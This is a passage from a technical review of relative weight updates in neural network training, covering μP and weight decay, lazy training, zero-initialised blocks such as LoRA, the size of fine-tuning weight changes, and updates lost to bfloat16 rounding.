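Weight decay complicates this, because the relative update at equilibrium is proportional to √(ηλ). If λ stays the same, dividing η by m makes the relative update √m times smaller, as μP prescribes. "Independent" weight decay multiplies λ by m when η is divided by m, so the equilibrium relative update is the same at every width. This contradicts μP, but several groups had found that μP transfers learning rates well only with independent decay.

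Kosson, Welborn and colleagues reproduced this finding with Llama-style models of up to one billion parameters, trained on about 20 billion tokens. The table shows the best learning rates before division by m.

| Weight decay | Best rate, width 128 | Best rate, width 2,048 | Loss at width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.801 |
| Standard | 0.008 | 0.064 | 2.798 |
| None | 0.016 | 0.064 | 2.815 |

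Standard decay gave just as good a loss after retuning, so the advantage of independent decay lies in transfer, not in the final quality.

The measured alignments explain the result. In a typical feed-forward matrix, the alignment ratio soon fell to about 1 at both widths. Halfway through training, the ratio was close to 1 in every layer, whereas μP's assumptions imply a ratio of about 45 for most matrices in the widest model. When the ratio is 1, a relative update of 1% changes the features by about 1% at any width. The relative update is therefore a misleading measure of the change in features early in training, but a good one for most of the run. The ratio also fell without weight decay, so decay does not cause it to fall.

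The update alignment depends on width when batches are large. Under gradient descent on a batch of B examples, a neuron's output for one example changes because of that example's own gradient and the gradients of the other B − 1. If the examples are unrelated, each of the others contributes about 1/√C as much as the example itself, where C is the number of inputs to the layer, but together they add up randomly to about √B times a single contribution. The others therefore dominate when B is much larger than C. In a language model every token counts as an example, so these batches contained about a million examples, while the layers had at most 6,144 inputs.

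Similar gradients hide this effect at first. In a simplified model, the update alignment is approximately

√(1/C + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ)),

where φ compares the squared size of the gradients' common part with that of their differences. For C = 2,048 and a batch of a million tokens, φ = 0.1 gives an alignment of 0.30, and φ = 0 gives 0.022. Relative to random weights, the alignment ratio falls from about 14 to 1.

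The weights also change, becoming mostly a sum of past updates as their initial values decay. If past updates line up with the inputs about as well as the current one does, the ratio is again close to 1. Kosson and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

They conclude that μP helps in practice mainly by acting as an extra warm-up. Dividing η by m and multiplying λ by m makes the first relative updates m times smaller, and the difference fades as the weight norms settle. Without μP's scaling, even a linear warm-up over half the run gave poor transfer. Adding an exponential warm-up worked better, and the best learning rate was then 0.008 at all three widths tested, although training was less stable at high rates.

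Training with fixed weight norms tests the idea most directly, because the learning rate then sets the relative update. The best rate shifted with width much as μP predicts in runs of 100 steps, but hardly shifted in runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps. The Hyperball sweeps by Wen and colleagues match the longer runs. μP predicts a fourfold shift in the best relative update over their 16-fold range of widths, far more than they found.

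Muon may avoid the early problem. Kosson and colleagues suggest that its updates can keep a low, constant alignment throughout training. This could explain why Hägele and colleagues, who used Muon with fixed norms, got a lower loss without warm-up.

### Lazy training

A small relative change in the weights can also have a large effect when the output is a small difference between large numbers. The function f = 1000·(a·b − 1) outputs 0 at a = b = 1. Raising a by 0.1% raises the output by 1. Without the factor of 1000, a would have to double to raise the output by 1.

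*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) studies training in which the loss falls substantially while the slopes of the output with respect to the weights hardly change. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. For example, suppose f = 1000·(ab − 1), with a and b both starting at 1. To bring f from 0 to 1, gradient descent raises a and b by about 0.05% each, so the slopes, 1000·b and 1000·a, also grow by only about 0.05%. Without the factor of 1000, the weights and the slopes would have to grow by about 41%.

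In general, if the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large α, the distance that the weights move in a given training time is at most proportional to 1/α. (The loss is divided by α² to keep the speed of learning comparable.) Chizat and colleagues derive a criterion that accounts for the scale of the output:

κ = ‖f − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²,

where y is the target and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. Training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1. For the example with a target of 1, κ is 0.0005 with the factor of 1000 and 0.5 without it.

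The rescaling symmetry still holds here, so the same relative changes have the same effect at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), but this doesn't imply that 0.1% is a small change for every function. The relative change correctly predicts how little the slopes change, which is what deep relative trust concerns, but it doesn't predict the effect on the loss, because the loss compares f with its target in absolute units, as with the single linear map.

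Larger initial weights can also make training lazy. If the output is proportional to the q-th power of the weights and starts at zero, multiplying the initial weights by c has the same effect on κ as multiplying the output by c^q. In a scale-invariant network, larger initial weights would only lower the effective learning rate.

Very wide networks can become lazy without an explicit factor. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from m neurons, divided by √m. Random initial contributions of size 1 mostly cancel, but training can change all of them in a helpful direction, so the changes add up. If each contribution changes by 1/√m, the output changes by 1. With a million neurons, each contribution changes by 0.1%. If the network divided the sum by m instead, each contribution would have to change by about 1 for the same effect. Chizat and colleagues cite a proof that networks with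 standard initialisation become lazy as all their layers grow without limit. μP is designed to keep networks learning features at any width.

Networks that perform well in practice are far from this limit. On CIFAR-10, wide versions of the image classifiers VGG-11 and ResNet reached 89.7% and 91.0% accuracy with ordinary training, but 61.7% and 56.7% when made lazy with α = 10,000,000. The lazy networks also fitted their training data poorly, so slow optimisation accounts for some of the gap.

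### Blocks that start at zero

The relative update of a block is undefined if its weights are all zero. A step proportional to the norm of the weights never moves such a block, unless the optimiser sets a lower limit on the step size, as LAMB does.

Biases usually start at zero. LoRA usually starts its matrix B at zero so that the adapter does not change the pretrained model at first. In *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), the matrices that adjust how a network's several residual streams mix also start at zero. The paper trains them with AdamW, whose steps do not depend on the weight norm.

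*Adafactor* (2018) introduced an optimiser that multiplies a relative step by the root mean square of the weights, but never by less than a small constant. *Toward Understanding Why Adam Converges Faster Than SGD for Transformers* (2023) gives a version in which this constant is 0.001 and the relative step is at most 0.01. A matrix that starts at zero can therefore change by a root mean square of up to 0.00001 per step. If every step has this size and the same direction, the root mean square of the matrix reaches 0.001 after 100 steps. It can then grow by 1% per step and reach 0.02 after another 300.

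*OrScale* (2026) applies a trust ratio to Muon with a similar lower limit. It also sets an upper limit, which prevents the runaway growth of proportional steps described earlier.

Hyperball keeps each matrix it controls at its initial norm, so a matrix that started at zero would stay at zero. Wen and colleagues avoid this by initializing these matrices with random entries.

When a block's weights are all zero, it makes more sense to compare the update with whatever the block's output is added to. Suppose a LoRA layer has a pretrained matrix W_0 of norm 100, and the first step gives B·A a norm of 0.1. The combined matrix W_0 + B·A has changed by 0.1%, which is well defined even though the relative update of B is undefined because B started at zero.

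### How much fine-tuning changes the weights

Fine-tuning often changes trained weights only slightly. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured the relative change in weights between released versions of language models, averaged over their attention and feed-forward matrices.

| Training stage or model | Relative weight change |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 9.8% |
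| OLMo 2 1B, direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% |
| Seven instruction-following models, compared with their base models | 1.2–12.7% |
| Three models specialised in code or mathematics, compared with their base models | 89–156% |

Altaf tested whether size alone determines the effect by replacing the real update of Qwen3-0.6B, whose size is 12.7% of that of the weights, with random updates of the same norm in every matrix. The base model solved 59.5% of the school mathematics problems in the benchmark GSM8K, and the real instruction-following model solved 64.5%, each with its own prompt format. With two random updates, the model solved 4.1% and 4.8%. A third update kept the real update's singular values but randomised its directions, and the model solved 5.8%. This third update had the same Frobenius and spectral norms as the real one,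 so the difference in their scores must come from direction.

Which update has the larger effect also depends on the task. On Wikipedia text, the random updates raised perplexity from 18.1 to 33.1, while the real update raised it to 50.1 because an instruction-following model no longer predicts plain text well.

A second experiment used DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Altaf trained one model on real preferences and another on the same pairs with half the labels swapped at random. The two updates had the same norm and similar singular values. On new pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, while the other did so 51% of the time, close to chance. Comparing behaviour on relevant tasks is therefore a better way to judge fine-tuning than measuring the size of the weight change.

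A larger update in the same direction does not always improve a model more. In a separate test, shrinking Qwen3-0.6B's real update by about a quarter raised its GSM8K score from 62.3% to 65.8%, while accuracy on harder science questions seemed to fall.

### Updates lost in rounding

A weight stored in bfloat16 doesn't change if an update is smaller than about 0.2–0.4% of its value. The format keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), an update of 0.00001 is too small to change 88% of the weights in the action-producing part of SmolVLA, a robot-control model.

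The threshold applies to each weight separately, so the relative update of a whole block does not determine how much of the update is lost to rounding. Suppose all weights in a block have the same size and the relative update is 0.1%. If the update is spread evenly, every weight changes by 0.1% and rounding removes the whole update. If it is concentrated in 1% of the weights, each of those changes by 1%, which is large enough not to be rounded away. Altaf discarded a first round of fine-tuning runs that stored weights in bfloat16, because 77–98% of the weights had never changed.

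The usual remedy is to accumulate small updates in a 32-bit master copy of the weights and run the network with a rounded copy. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, studied this setup during reinforcement learning on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

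The low learning rate of 0.000003 explains this. Adam typically moves a weight by about that much per step, which is usually too little to change the rounded value of a weight larger than about 0.0008. A weight near 0.02 that starts exactly on a bfloat16 value needs about 20 such steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes. According to *Draw Once* (2026), the rounded model that generates answers during reinforcement learning can therefore lag many steps behind the master copy.

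Many weights look unchanged even after a full training run. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 68.5–96% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) examined more recent models with a test designed for bfloat16 and found 36–92% after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding that weights no longer stay unchanged when training uses 32-bit precision throughout, so these figures do not show that learning was confined to a small set of weights.

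Rounding can also magnify a small update. Some systems run models in an 8-bit format whose neighbouring values are about 6–12% apart. *Draw Once* found that about 6.2% of the matrix weights in nine released bfloat16 models lay exactly halfway between two 8-bit values. An arbitrarily small update to one of these weights can move its rounded value by a full interval.
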